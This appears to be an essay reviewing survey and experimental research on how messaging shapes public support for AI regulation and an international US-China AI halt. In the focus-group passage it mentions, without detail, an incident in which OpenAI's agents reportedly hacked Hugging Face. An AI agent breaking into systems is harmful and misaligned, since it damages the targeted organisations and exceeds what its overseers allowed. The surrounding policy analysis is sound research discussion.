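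People can want their country to lead in AI and still support cooperation. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports whom respondents to the same RAND survey would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose a specific kind of organisation, more than half chose a multinational partnership or a public-private one. People who cared more about American leadership were more likely to choose some organisation, including a multinational partnership, than to answer "none of the above". The question didn't specify which countries would belong to the partnership, though, so many people may have pictured one with allies.

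### AI's benefits and an agreement's benefits

A positive message can describe the benefits of AI or the benefits of an agreement to limit it. Only the second kind, such as "Both countries get a year to test the systems they have," is a mutual-gain frame for a restraint agreement. A message like "AI will cure diseases" could make restraint look like a bigger sacrifice.

The best experimental evidence on praising AI concerns AI's effects on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans a positive message about how AI can save energy, a negative message about how much energy it uses, or no message. The table shows how much each message changed the average answer compared with no message. Answers about beliefs and regulation were on a scale from −100 to 100.

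| Question | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for the environment? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The messages changed beliefs much more than they changed support for regulation. The paper's abstract says that positive messages lowered support, but the combined effect of the two positive messages narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The message attributed to a news outlet produced a statistically significant drop of 6 points, but the one attributed to a scientist did not produce a significant drop.

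Brodeur and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction. This was legitimate because they had registered their predictions in advance, but one-sided tests are more lenient than the more common two-sided tests. Under two-sided tests, the effect of the news version of the positive message and the combined effect of the negative messages would both fall just short of significance. The experiment gives only weak evidence that praising AI reduces support for regulating it. It gives stronger evidence that praise increases support for subsidising AI, although the positive message was about saving energy in buildings.

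*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a similar pattern for weapons in a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. People who saw AI as beneficial were substantially more supportive of military AI, but so were people who saw it as risky, which the researchers had not expected. These are correlations, so they can't show whether telling people about AI's benefits or risks would change their support for military AI.

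People who expect large benefits from AI can still have reason to support a halt. Suppose AI would bring benefits worth 10 a year for 30 years, and an accident could wipe out all of them. If the risk of an accident is 10%, the expected benefit is 90% of 300, or 270. If a halt gives up one year of benefits but cuts the risk to 5%, the expected benefit is 95% of 290, or 275.5, which is 5.5 more. If AI's benefits were twice as large, the halt's advantage would also double, to 11. But someone who considered only the delay would see the loss double from 10 to 20.

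A minister who wants to praise AI could therefore describe a halt as protecting its benefits. This would combine a mutual-gain frame with a loss-avoidance frame. It would need testing, because people who hear a short message might take in the enthusiasm for AI and miss how its benefits depend on safety.

### Catastrophic or everyday risks

Advocates of limits also disagree about whether to warn that AI could cause a catastrophe or to talk about everyday concerns such as jobs and children.

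Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue for messages about everyday risks. They expect people to dismiss warnings of extinction because people dislike thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience of anything similar. To test this, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Participants saw the messages in sets of four and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

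This method measures which messages people prefer, not whether any of them changes support for a policy. A message can be the least compelling of four and still persuade people who would otherwise have heard nothing. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One unpopular line about AI as a therapist lowered the mental health category's overall result, and a differently written warning about extinction might have done better. The researchers work for advocacy and communications organisations, so they have practical experience but also a professional interest in the result.

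Catastrophic warnings don't appear to distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits. People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks, and reading about catastrophe didn't displace that concern. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi argued that public debate shouldn't treat the two kinds of risk as alternatives. The results remove one objection to catastrophic warnings, but they don't show that such warnings increase support for limits.

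A real incident may make catastrophe easier to believe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 that reacted to a script about AI risk. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the script described how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizeable persuasive effect.

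The two rounds weren't a randomised comparison. The second script also acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a stronger one that it is dehumanising. News coverage could have changed between the rounds too. A proper test would randomly assign people to scripts that differed only in whether they mentioned the attack.

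Even so, the focus groups and the message rankings conflict less than they first appear to, because both suggest that people respond better to something concrete than to an abstract threat. Trippenbach and colleagues collected their data in October 2025, nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, when advocates had no comparable incident to describe. The focus group script also began with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, before moving on to catastrophe.

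Which danger advocates emphasize should also depend on the policy they want. Worries about jobs might lead voters to demand retraining, and worries about children might lead them to demand rules for chatbots, but neither policy would stop a company from training a more powerful model. In the first round of focus groups, people supported six government measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Those measures included safety testing and an emergency off switch, but not an international halt. Advocates might therefore be able to win domestic rules without convincing people that AI could be catastrophic, but they might still need to convince them before asking for a halt.

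### Public trust in a rival

Even voters who accept the danger may doubt that a rival would keep its side of an agreement. In the focus groups, some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement. This suggests that distrust of China can be a reason to want a treaty rather than to reject one, as long as people think the treaty would bind China. But this evidence comes from only a few men, and they didn't have to judge a particular inspection system.

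Zhang and Dafoe also asked Americans how likely it was that the United States and China could cooperate on AI problems. The average answer was 48% for making AI safe and aligned with human values, and 40% for preventing surveillance that violates privacy. People who expect cooperation to fail about half the time might respond better to evidence about inspections than to a description of what both countries would gain. But these figures are from 2018, and they measure how likely people thought cooperation was, not whether they expected China to comply after signing an agreement.

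Lack of enthusiasm for international rules may be a problem in both countries. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China. In a conjoint experiment, participants chose between imaginary AI regulations that put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

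Across all seven countries, people chose regulations that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They also preferred international to national regulation, but by only about 3 points. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation, but people in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to an agreement on frontier AI, did not. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese participants preferred national regulation. The preference for safety was also weakest in China, where it was not statistically significant.

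Even the less popular options received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so people who preferred national rules might still accept an international agreement. The preference for international regulation was stronger for military AI, where one country's choices most obviously affect another. People who saw AI as risky put more weight on safety, although the survey can't show whether raising their sense of risk would have changed their choices. Educated, well-paid professionals and managers put less weight on safety than other people did, which might matter if officials and executives share their views.

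### An untested comparison

Lundgren and Tallberg varied the features of a regulation, not how it was described, so their experiment shows which features Chinese participants prefer but not which wording would persuade them. *Beyond Killer Robots* also included people in China, but it measured how attitudes to AI relate to support for its military use. There seems to be no published experiment in China that tests different ways of describing an AI treaty.

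A direct test would describe the same halt, including its length, limits and inspections, to people in both countries. One group would read only these terms. The other groups would also read what each country gains, what each gives up, or what disaster the halt might prevent. Researchers would ask people whether they supported the halt and whether they expected the other country to comply, since wording might change either answer. They could also vary the inspections at random to compare the effects of wording and terms.

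If half the public supported the halt and a message changed that by 3 percentage points, such an experiment would need about 4,400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With four groups in each of two countries, that is about 35,000 people, two and a half times as many as Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed.
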